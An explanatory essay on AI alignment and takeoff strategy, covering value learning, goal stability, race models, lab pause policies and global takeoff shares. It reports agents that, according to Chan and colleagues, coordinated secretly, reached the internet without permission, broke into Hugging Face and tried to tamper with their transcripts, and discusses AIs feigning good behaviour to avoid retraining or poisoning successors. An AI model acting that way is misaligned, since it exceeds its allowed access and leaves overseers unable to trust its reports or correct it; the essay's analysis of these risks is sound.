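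Soares denied ever counting this among the hard parts. A model may know what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre, he said, but that does not solve the problem he was worried about. In his view, choosing something worth aiming for is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and most of the difficulty is getting an AI to aim for it. Barnett agreed that his own argument left this second part open.

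Part of the disagreement came from using "human values" to mean two things, what people say when asked and what they would conclude if they knew more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can learn the first. The second matters more for an AI choosing among options that nobody has discussed, since people's present opinions don't cover them.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also addresses the possibility that GPT-4 understands morality without caring about it, or is lying about what it wants. He finds it simpler to suppose that good behaviour generalises from training to new situations, as other abilities of such models do. He accepts that this does not immediately show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align, but he expects it to help that judging work is usually easier than producing it.

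In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a reason for such generalisation. AIs that learn from human writing through processes similar to human learning should end up in a small part of the space of possible minds, close to humans, even if that space is vast. Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to give an AI even a goal as simple as duplicating a strawberry. Pope replies that an AI with such a narrow goal is an odd place to start, because human goals are many and general. He would begin with an AI with goals like these and then direct it towards duplicating strawberries.

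Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments of this type in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They deny that alignment lies on a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour today, and most of them would not lead it to leave humans anything worthwhile later. They also argue that an AI with almost every human value except novelty could still produce a bad future.

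Evidence from language models has weakened the older argument in one respect. The threat is now less that a project will leave some part of human values out of its description than that its AI will know what people value and act on something else. Everyday good behaviour is some evidence against that, because a model with alien motives would need a reason to behave well in so many different situations. But an AI that wanted to avoid retraining would have such a reason, and the good behaviour has been observed in models that people can still correct.

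### Goals that survive every rewrite

The winner of a local takeoff will rewrite itself or build successors, perhaps many times, so it will not remain the system that its developers tested. Yudkowsky therefore asks for an AI that improves itself with enough fidelity to "knowably keep these preferences stable".

He has one reason for optimism, which is that an AI with good goals would not want to discard them, just as a paperclip maximiser would not want to turn itself into something else. But an AI can want to preserve its goals and still make a mistake, especially if it does not fully understand how it works. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging the goals beyond repair, the chance that they survive is 90% after ten rewrites and 37% after a hundred. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to be about 0.01%.

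If an early AI already has bad goals, its tendency to preserve them becomes dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AIs could "poison" the development of their successors. An AI that writes the training code or chooses the training data could pass its goals to the next model in ways that overseers would struggle to detect. The lead project therefore has to meet the standard before it hands much of its research over to an AI. That may be well before the AI is powerful enough to take control.

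Yudkowsky also thinks humans probably get only one chance to build something smarter than themselves that cares about the future they want. He thinks any attempt to set limits on what a smarter mind could do is unreliable, because it will look for possibilities nobody has thought of, so he picks policies that do not depend on such limits. People usually make a new technology safe by repairing it after it fails, but in the extremely local case, the first failure that matters could also remove the ability to repair anything.

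Christiano answers that weaker systems will provide much evidence in advance about whether AIs respect their overseers' wishes. That evidence is more informative if abilities grow smoothly, so that the last model tested closely resembles the one that takes over the research. If abilities jump late, as in Yudkowsky's local extreme, the project has to rely on a model that it tested under quite different conditions.

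### Why a careful project is slower

Keeping goals stable takes time, because a Friendly AI project may have to delay self-improvement until its AI can prove that a change preserves its goals. A less careful project can let a much weaker AI try changes more or less at random and keep whatever makes it more capable. In another footnote, Yudkowsky calls the delay a significant handicap, even if the careful project has more hardware or better researchers.

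He allows that a project might ease this standard somewhat by making an AI's suggestions safe before using them, or by showing that a whole class of improvements cannot cause catastrophic errors. A faster routine for multiplying matrices is a plausible example, since engineers can compare its results with those of the old routine. A new training method is much harder to show to be safe, because it may change the next model's goals.

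How much caution handicaps a project depends on r, the returns to self-improvement. In Burtsev's model, self-improvement amplifies itself only if more than a fraction 1/r of possible improvements reach the next system. Suppose a careful project can verify 60% of the improvements its AI finds and rejects the rest, while a careless one accepts them all. At r = 2, both projects take off, although the careful one's reproduction number is 1.2 instead of 2. At r = 1.3, the careful project's reproduction number is only 0.78, so its progress dies out while the careless project's accelerates.

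Checking each generation also takes time. If a generation takes three months and checking adds one, ten generations take 40 months instead of 30. Those ten extra months shorten the project's lead over its rivals.

Nobody knows how to carry out Yudkowsky's kind of proof on a modern neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. A project today would have to rely on tests, attempts to interpret the network's inner workings, and human review. These give weaker assurance than a proof, and human review doesn't get faster as the AI improves. Yudkowsky thinks it should be possible to design an AI that does not want to improve faster than its programmers can verify, but he expects this to be difficult to express within the AI's own preferences.

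### Whose instructions the AI follows

An AI can meet every technical requirement described so far and still be bad for most humans. Corrigibility makes this problem more pressing, because an AI that does what its overseers want is only as good as those overseers. In a local takeoff, the overseers all work for a single project.

Chan and colleagues point out that the existing checks on power, within and between states and companies, work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. People with privileged or secret access to the best AIs could, for example, use them to persuade key decision-makers. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. In the longer run, someone who automates the main functions of a state with obedient AIs would need fewer such people to seize or keep power.

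The leaders of a project could also misuse the AI before anyone else knows what it can do. Someone who controls the training could give it a secret loyalty to one person. If the AI then helps build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them. A secret loyalty is harder to detect than an accidental flaw, because the person responsible may know how the tests work.

One remedy would be an AI that refuses certain orders, including orders to help its owners seize power or hide its training from others. But such an AI would also resist some kinds of correction, so if it misjudges which orders to refuse, people may be unable to fix it. The project could instead require several people or outside institutions to approve important instructions and changes. The AI would stay corrigible, but no single person could correct it in secret. This works only if the outsiders can see what the project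 is doing. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they decide to use AIs more widely in their own research, how they oversee those AIs, and what incidents occur.

A Friendly AI must meet a higher standard than obedience. Yudkowsky describes an AI whose preferences the programmers choose, but he wants them to choose an idealised form of what humans value. A project could have the skill to build an AI with chosen preferences and still use that skill for something else.

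### What developers can show today

A lead project would need evidence about its AI's motives, about the goals of the successors it builds, and about its behaviour once nobody can stop it. Developers mostly have evidence about behaviour in tests, and even a perfect test record would not rule out rare sabotage. If 10,000 runs show no sabotage, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate under similar conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. Chan and colleagues think that a single company could run an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a million such AIs doing one task a day each could still commit 300 acts of sabotage a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. These figures also hold only if the AI behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

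Actual AIs have not always been corrigible. Before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents tasks to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with their transcripts. A corrigible AI would at least stay within the limits its overseers set and leave its transcripts alone.

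The incident bears on the dispute between Christiano and his critics. Models that can answer difficult questions about human morality could presumably have predicted that OpenAI would object to all this. If so, they knew what their overseers wanted but failed to act on it, as Soares would expect. People still discovered what had happened despite the tampering, so they had a chance to correct it. Current systems disobey only sometimes, which is consistent with Barnett's observation that they usually behave well. That may be enough for a tool that people can repair, but an AI that is about to become the only one that matters needs a far better record.

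Developers could test the basin of attraction more directly. If corrigibility reinforces itself, each generation that helps to train the next should pass on fewer faults than it inherited. A company could give a small model a known fault, let it help to build a successor, and estimate c by measuring how much of the fault remains. It could repeat the experiment with larger faults to find the edge of the basin. The results would apply only to models that people can still oversee. No AI yet designs its successors alone, so nobody can observe how goals change when one does.

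## Local takeoff: lead time, rivals and restraint

A project that knows how to build a Friendly AI may still finish behind one that doesn't. Yudkowsky asks for sufficient effort from "the lead project at any given point", but nobody can tell today which project will lead when AIs take over the research. In recent years the best model has typically stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. The standard therefore applies to every project that could be first.

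If five projects are equally likely to win and one of them is careless, the chance of a careless winner is 20%. In practice it would be higher, because the careless project saves the time that the others spend on safety.

### Lead time as a budget

Guaranteeing that an AI is friendly may take extra time or money, or reduce its performance. Researchers call this burden a safety tax. Let D be the resulting delay in months. Let L be the leader's lead time, the number of months the second project needs to reach the leader's current position. If the second project does no safety work, the leader can do this work and stay first only if D is less than L.

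Suppose the leading project is four months ahead of its rival. If safety work delays it by two months, it still finishes two months ahead. If the delay is twelve months, the rival finishes eight months before it, and the leader's safety work then helps only if the rival adopts it.

If a rival also spends D′ months on safety, the leader stays first as long as D − D′ is less than L. When both spend twelve months, the leader keeps its four-month lead, so it can meet even a very time-consuming standard and stay first if everyone else has to meet it too.

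High returns on reinvestment widen the gap in capability but do not give the leader more time, because the rival is still only four months behind. The next table uses the earlier example of two equal projects that share nothing, now four months apart. The leader pauses to work on safety after a thousandfold gain, while the rival continues.

| Months since the leader stopped | Leader's advantage at r = 1 | Leader's advantage at r = 2 |
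|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 69 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 42 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 22 times |
| 3 | 1.1 times | 8 times |
| 4 | none | none |

At r = 2, with one month left, the leader is still eight times as efficient as its rival. Anyone who judged by the size of that gap would badly overestimate the time remaining.

A large gap could still give the leading project more time for safety work if its AI restrained competitors, as in Yudkowsky's local extreme. But using the AI this way before finishing that work would give enormous power to a system the project had not yet shown to be friendly.

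### Spending the lead early or late

A project gets more safety research out of a month of delay if it delays later, when its AIs can do more of the work. Suppose the twelve months of safety work consist of ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for training runs and human reviewers. AIs that think ten times as fast as humans would do the thinking in one month, so the work would take three months and fit into a four-month lead.

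The number of AIs also grows. If the AIs working on safety start out equal to 100 human researchers, they do about 33 researcher-years of work in four months. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, they do about 330 in the same time. This is a good argument for saving most of the lead until the AIs are capable. It fails if too much of the delay is waiting that more AI labour can't shorten. For example, a four-month lead isn't enough if the work includes five months of waiting.

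However, a project that saves its lead for later may lose it before using it. If theft or a leak has a 10% chance of wiping out the lead in any given month, the lead has a 28% chance of surviving a year.

The project also has to stop at the right point. When returns are high, later gains come so quickly that the AIs may be good enough to do most of the safety work, but not yet too dangerous to use, for only one or two training runs. A project that planned to stop there would have to recognise the moment and forgo further progress just when a month of it was worth the most.

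A third problem is that the AIs doing the safety work may themselves be misaligned and, as Chan and colleagues warn, corrupt their successors. The project therefore has to establish early that it can trust its first AI researchers. It also needs early protection against theft, which could eliminate the lead time it needs for safety work.

### A model of the race

Even a project with enough time may prefer to use it to get further ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this choice with a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

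1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, since precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

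The teams' enmity is e. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the full difference between the weakest and the strongest possible team.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

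The case in which everyone knows every team's capability is closest to the lead-time budget. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then receive about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) · s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if e · s is greater than Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

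Lower enmity (e) lets the leader spend more on safety, as a longer lead would. At e = 1, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety, but at e = 0.5 it can spend twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather see a safe rival succeed than win with a dangerous AI.

In another version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth e · s to it. But the team already wins one time in n, and its AI is less safe in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(e · n). If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/(e · (n − 1) + 1), so the least capable teams take the greatest risks.

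The next table gives the resulting probability of a disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

The formulas in the paper are correct, but Armstrong and colleagues overstate a result in their abstract, where they write that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is never worse than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, or public knowledge, where each team knows everyone's. But when capability matters little and enmity is below 1, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as they acknowledge later. With two teams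 and an enmity of 0.1, publishing everyone's capabilities reduces the risk from 39% to 10%.

A team that knows only its own capability has to guard against rivals whose capability it doesn't know, so if it is weak it reduces its safety precautions, even when it is well ahead. If it knew the size of its lead, it would know it could take more precautions. When capability matters much more, public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk with two teams is 3% under private knowledge and 10% under public knowledge. Most teams then know that they are strong enough to be careful, but under public knowledge a close race still leads the top two to reduce their precautions.

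More teams generally mean more risk, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams have private knowledge and capability matters a lot. The main danger in that case is a weak winner, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When capability matters little, extra teams raise the risk at ordinary levels of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues say they "certainly" do, but if enmity is below 1/7, adding a third team to two lowers the risk slightly, for example from 39% to 38% at an enmity of 0.1.

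In this model, reducing the enmity between teams can lower the risk more than reducing the number of teams. With public knowledge and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%. Halving the enmity between those two teams to 0.5 then lowers it to 42%.

The model treats safety as a matter of degree, whereas Yudkowsky thinks there is a sharp threshold. If every shortcut led to certain disaster and all the teams knew it, a team that took one to win would receive 0, while letting a careful rival win would give it 1 − e, so no team with an enmity below 1 would take a shortcut. With a sharp threshold, the race is dangerous mainly because teams don't know where the threshold is, and the most optimistic team has the least reason to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues leave out disagreements about risk by assuming every team knows exactly how risky its choices are.

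### Joining the leader

A rival that joins the leader no longer threatens to overtake it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most kinds of work, would leave too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

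If the second project is four months behind and the third is six months behind, such a promise extends the leader's lead time from four months to six. The leader may also get the second project's chips and researchers. But the gain in time is small unless the third project is far behind or also joins.

The trigger also works poorly when the lead is only a few months. When one project has an even chance of success within two years, a rival four months behind has nearly the same chance, and each could expect the other to step aside. Each would also have to judge the other careful enough to deserve help.

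OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not repeat the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out, but does not withdraw it either. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could amount to a joint pause, but unlike the charter, the statement does not say what would trigger it or who would give way.

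Merging projects in advance avoids having to decide at the last minute who steps aside. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. In the table, going from five teams to two at constant enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. But if several companies merged into one national project, other countries might see it as a threat and start rival projects. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk with public knowledge would stay at about 67%, because the higher enmity would cancel out the benefit of having fewer teams.

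A single project also has more power over everyone else and fewer competitors to expose its abuses. Altman wants AI spread widely for this reason, and says OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". But spreading AI widely also means that more projects could be first, which makes it harder to give the winner time for safety.

### Giving a careful project the advantage

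Governments or donors could also try to choose who leads, and Yudkowsky thinks policy might give what he calls a "nice" project the advantage. He would want that project to have the smartest researchers if better algorithms matter more than hardware, and the most computing power if hardware matters more than the differences between researchers.

If safety delays a careful project by twelve months, it needs more chips than its rival to reach a thousandfold gain first. The next table gives the required ratio of its chips to its rival's, calculated from the growth equation with λ = 1.

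| r | Chips needed if both start level | Chips needed with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times | 1.15 times |
| 1.3 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |

At low returns, a project can make up for a delay with relatively few extra chips, because the race lasts about five years and a small advantage in speed adds up to many months. At r = 2 the race takes only 1.4 years, so a project has to be much faster to make up for a year's delay. A head start is especially valuable in this case, since a lead of four months reduces the hardware the project needs by almost half.

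This approach requires someone to recognise the careful project before it has proved itself. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse powers over AI research by slowing down every company except its favourite. A company could also win support with promises about safety, then care less about them once its lead was secure.

### Pausing while ahead

A leader can also promise to use its lead to work on safety. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The firmest commitment to delay in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies only when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or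 until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition, meaning roughly that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In effect, this is a promise to use the lead only after AI has advanced that far.

Anthropic could keep the promise without finishing the safety work. If it had a four-month lead and twelve months of work to do, it could stop development for about four months and then resume with two thirds of the work undone. It may also never have clear evidence of a lead, since rivals can keep their best models private.

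Anthropic argues that an unconditional pause would be worse, because if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another of the company's reasons, which is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

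Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected it to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

The budget supports part of Anthropic's argument. A company with a four-month lead loses it by pausing for twelve months. But every company can make this argument, and each can say that its rivals would be less careful. If they all believe it, none of them pauses, although all of them might prefer that everyone did. Anthropic partly addresses this with a second commitment. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay its own work until it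 has done so. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a short pause. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, having already moved dozens. It has set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

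Mathur compares the six-week pause with the usual leads in the industry, which are a few months between the top US companies and six to twelve months between US and Chinese models. A company with a four-month lead would still have about two and a half months left after the pause. The pause is therefore evidence that a company will give up lead time for safety when the loss is well within what it can likely spare. A better test will come if six weeks prove too short. Amodei has said that he could extend the delay if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

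Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. This counts against the idea that shareholders will oppose any delay, but a single day's reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long one. Nolan also notes that Anthropic faces growing criticism from the AI safety community.

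A less conspicuous measure could matter more in a takeoff. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a generation takes three months, the wait adds about 15% to it. Over ten generations the waits add up to 140 days, which is more than a four-month lead. However high the returns are, a project that always waits 14 days can go through at most 26 generations a year. A rival that does not wait has no such limit, so the rule would slow the careful project the most, relative to that rival, in a very fast takeoff, which is also when the rule would be most useful.

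### Slowing every project

The safety tax stops being a competitive disadvantage if it applies to every developer. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the view that the risk is fixed. Mathur lists the five principles Amodei proposes for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their AIs, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work on site with much the same access as staff. The law would also restrict the use of AIs to improve AIs and regulate how fast development proceeds. Under such a law, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

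If such a law bound every US company, the nearest rival outside it would be in China. On Mathur's figures, the time available for safety work would grow from a few months to between six and twelve. Eight months of safety work might then be feasible, depending on the actual gap, but twelve months would still be too long without an agreement that included China.

The form of the pause also affects who will accept it. Suppose the leader reaches an agreed limit on capabilities four months before the second project. If each project must wait twelve months after reaching the limit, the leader resumes four months before its rival and keeps its lead. If everyone may resume on the same date, the second project uses the first four months to catch up, and both resume level. Leaders will prefer the first rule and runners-up the second, even if they agree about the danger.

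Chan and colleagues suggest a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, along with tools to verify that projects comply. They also propose working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Verification has to be quick relative to the length of the lead. If inspectors need five months to discover that the second project never stopped training, a four-month lead will be gone before they find out.

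States might also restrain one another by force. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which gives rivals a reason to strike first or threaten to. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, on this danger. They recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter others from rapidly expanding automated AI research.

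A credible threat could slow a leader that would not slow down voluntarily. If the threat applied to every project, it would work like an enforced pacing agreement. But a threat aimed only at the leader would shorten its lead and could leave it with less time for safety. It would also give every project a reason to hide its progress, which would make inspection harder.

Deterrence also depends on knowing when to act. An intelligence explosion is hard to recognise at first, so a state could attack a project that posed no threat, or act too late against a real one. Chan and colleagues therefore also recommend that countries share information about incidents, agree on how to report early warning signs and hold war games about an intelligence explosion. These measures might also reduce enmity between states, which in the race model would let a leader spend more of its time on safety.

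## Global takeoff: what a share of friendly AIs secures

Finishing first matters less if improvements spread among many AIs, because each friendly AI then adds something. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines a million cooperating AIs, only one of them friendly. A millionth of the universe would then go to purposes that humans value. He expects people who see diminishing returns in a larger population or a longer life to regard this as most of the possible value.

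A millionth of the universe is a great deal. If four billion galaxies are within reach and each has 100 billion stars, a millionth of them is 4,000 galaxies, or 50,000 stars for each of the eight billion people alive today.

### How much a small share is worth

Whether that is most of the possible value depends on how quickly returns to resources diminish. Suppose friendly AIs control a share x of the universe, and that this share is worth x^a, so that controlling everything is worth 1. If a = 1, value is proportional to the share. If a = 0.1, a share ten times as large is worth only 26% more.

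| Outcome | Value if a = 1 | Value if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A certain millionth | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
| A certain 10% | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| A 10% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If value is proportional to the share, a millionth is worth almost nothing, and a certain 10% is exactly as good as a 10% chance of everything. If a = 0.1, the certain 10% is almost eight times as good as the gamble. A certain millionth is then worth 0.25 of the total value, which is also better than the gamble but is not "most" of the value. A millionth is worth more than half only if a is below about 0.05.

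The right value of a is a moral question. Someone who thinks that every additional happy life adds equally to the value of the future should set it at 1. Someone who mainly wants the people alive today and their descendants to have long, good lives may set it close to 0, since those people could hardly use more than a few thousand galaxies. Yudkowsky's footnote describes what follows for someone who holds the second view, but doesn't argue for either.

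The calculation also assumes that what the other AIs do with the rest of the universe is neither valuable nor harmful. If they filled part of it with suffering, a good outcome in a millionth of the universe might not make up for that, however much people valued the first few galaxies.

One friendly AI in a million gets a millionth of the resources only if all the AIs are equally large. In many economies, a few participants own far more than the rest. Suppose the largest AI has twice as much as the second largest, three times as much as the third, and so on. The largest then owns about 7% of everything, while an AI in the middle of the ranking owns about a seventh of a millionth. This hardly matters at a = 0.1, where the middle AI's share is worth 0.21 instead of the 0.25 it would be worth if all shares were equal, but at a = 1 it matters a great deal whether the friendly AI is one of the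 large ones.

### Whether other AIs leave the share alone

A share is worth having only if its owner can keep it. In Yudkowsky's definition of an extremely global takeoff, owners keep their shares because the leading AIs neither eliminate those that fall behind nor absorb them, "the way strong countries used to conquer weak countries". He does not argue that AIs would behave this way.

The other AIs would gain little by seizing a very small share from the friendly AIs. If they divided a share x in proportion to what they already had, each would grow by a fraction x/(1 − x). If x were a millionth, each would grow by 0.0001%. If there were five equally large AIs and one was friendly, the other four could each grow by 25% by taking its resources. A 20% share is therefore much more tempting to seize than a millionth, although it is easier to defend.

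When there are many AIs of similar size, each also has a reason to oppose seizures, since it could be the next victim. A friendly AI would benefit from a rule against theft that the others upheld for their own sake. It could also take part in agreements more easily than a human. Yudkowsky suggests that AIs could cooperate best if they knew each other's source code, or if each precisely adopted a particular decision theory. A friendly AI could offer the same assurances as any other AI. However, this only works if others can tell from an AI's code what it will do, which is not yet possible with neural networks.

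Such a rule would be fragile if the takeoff did not stay global. With high returns and slow spillovers, a small lead can grow until one AI is stronger than all the others together. That AI would no longer need the rule for its own protection, so the safety of every other share would depend on its goals.

### Whether friendly AIs keep up

Friendly AIs could also lose their share peacefully by growing more slowly than the others. If their annual growth rate is lower by c, the ratio of their resources to everyone else's is multiplied by e^(−ct) over t years. If they start with 10%, a disadvantage of one percentage point a year reduces their share to about 4% after a century. At five points a year, it falls below 0.1%.

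An economy of AIs might double every month, so it is more useful to count doublings than calendar years. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun emits roughly 20 trillion times as much. Growing from humanity's power use to the Sun's output takes 44 doublings, or less than four years at one doubling a month. The next table shows what remains of a 10% share after the other AIs have doubled their resources 44 times.

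| How much slower friendly AIs grow | Remaining share | Value if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No slower | 10% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 7.6% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.005% | 0.37 |

Here, 10% slower means that friendly AIs double nine times while the others double ten times. At that rate, people who value the future in proportion to the share would lose 95% of what friendly AIs had secured. People with a = 0.1 would lose about a quarter.

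A one-time delay does much less damage. If the AI economy doubles every year and friendly AIs start six months late but then grow just as fast, their 10% share falls to 7.3% and stays there. The safety tax therefore does the most damage when it keeps slowing friendly AIs down, for instance because a human must approve every important decision.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that competition would gradually eliminate much of what makes life worthwhile. Humour, love and art may have helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but in an economy of digital minds they might only use up resources, so minds that gave them up would grow faster. Minds might also hand over more and more of their functions to specialised programs, until nobody in a rich and productive civilisation was conscious. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control this process in the long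 run, for example by restricting or taxing the fastest-growing competitors. A singleton would provide the global coordination that is missing in Yudkowsky's extreme case.

Carl Shulman, who worked with Armstrong and Bostrom on the model of the AI race, is more optimistic that civilisations with good values can compete. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

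To do this, their self-replicating probes would have to carry instructions for what to do later. Each probe would already need an enormous amount of data to navigate and to copy itself, so the instructions might add only a billionth to it. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, and Shulman estimates that the extra mass could slow the journey by as little as one part in a trillion, which would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

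The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how much the Locusts can gain from this tiny advantage. In an infinite universe, they would eventually turn it into nearly complete control. Shulman also expects much less harmful mutation than in biological evolution, because computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct errors.

Hanson had earlier worried that colonisers would burn up most of the resources they passed to travel slightly faster. He accepted that a civilisation that controlled much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the unburned space, but only if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and then switched to using what it had. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The strategy also fails if colonies have to spend all their resources on defence, leaving nothing for happy lives.

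Bostrom and Shulman are partly discussing different kinds of agents. Bostrom's minds lose because they spend time and resources on what they value while they are still competing, whereas Shulman's Eudaimonians wait. A friendly AI can wait billions of years to create new happy lives, but it has to keep today's humans alive in the meantime.

Supporting humans quickly comes to take only a small part of a growing economy. If friendly AIs had 10% of an economy the size of today's, supplying all humans with the energy they use now would take ten times the AIs' share. After the economy had doubled ten times, it would take less than 1% of their share. The time humans need to make decisions does not shrink in the same way, so human oversight could be a larger handicap than human consumption.

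### Copying the strategies of unfriendly AIs

Shulman's probes are one example of a more general idea. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers an AI with bad goals that is trying to gain influence over the distant future. He assumes that for any strategy it could use, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can use for many purposes. If so, people can gather resources as an unfriendly AI would and decide later what they want from the distant future.

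The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both would win. Since this is impossible, the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Suppose humans with friendly AIs control 90% of the world's resources and one unfriendly AI controls 10%. The humans could divide into nine groups, each with as many resources as the unfriendly AI, and each group could copy the unfriendly AI's strategy. If every copy works as well as the original, humans can expect to keep their 90%.

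The argument is harder to apply to a small minority. One friendly AI in a million can copy the others' strategies if they are all as small as it is. But an unfriendly AI that controls 90% of everything can use strategies that only work at that size, such as conquering everyone else. Christiano's assumption applies only between groups of similar size, so it supports Yudkowsky's footnote only if power stays dispersed.

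Christiano lists several ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Aligning AIs may be too hard, so that humans have no AI advisers as capable as the unfriendly AIs.
- Humans are physically fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally effective threat to make in return.
- AIs may care more about the distant future than humans do and save more of their resources for it. Christiano thinks this would give them an advantage once, rather than one that keeps growing.

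In the comments, Wei Dai replies that even a single advantage could deprive humans of much of the potential value of the universe. If people would care more about the distant future after careful thought, their present impatience is a mistake they cannot undo later. Christiano shares some of this concern. He particularly worries that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would be worse than staying out of the competition.

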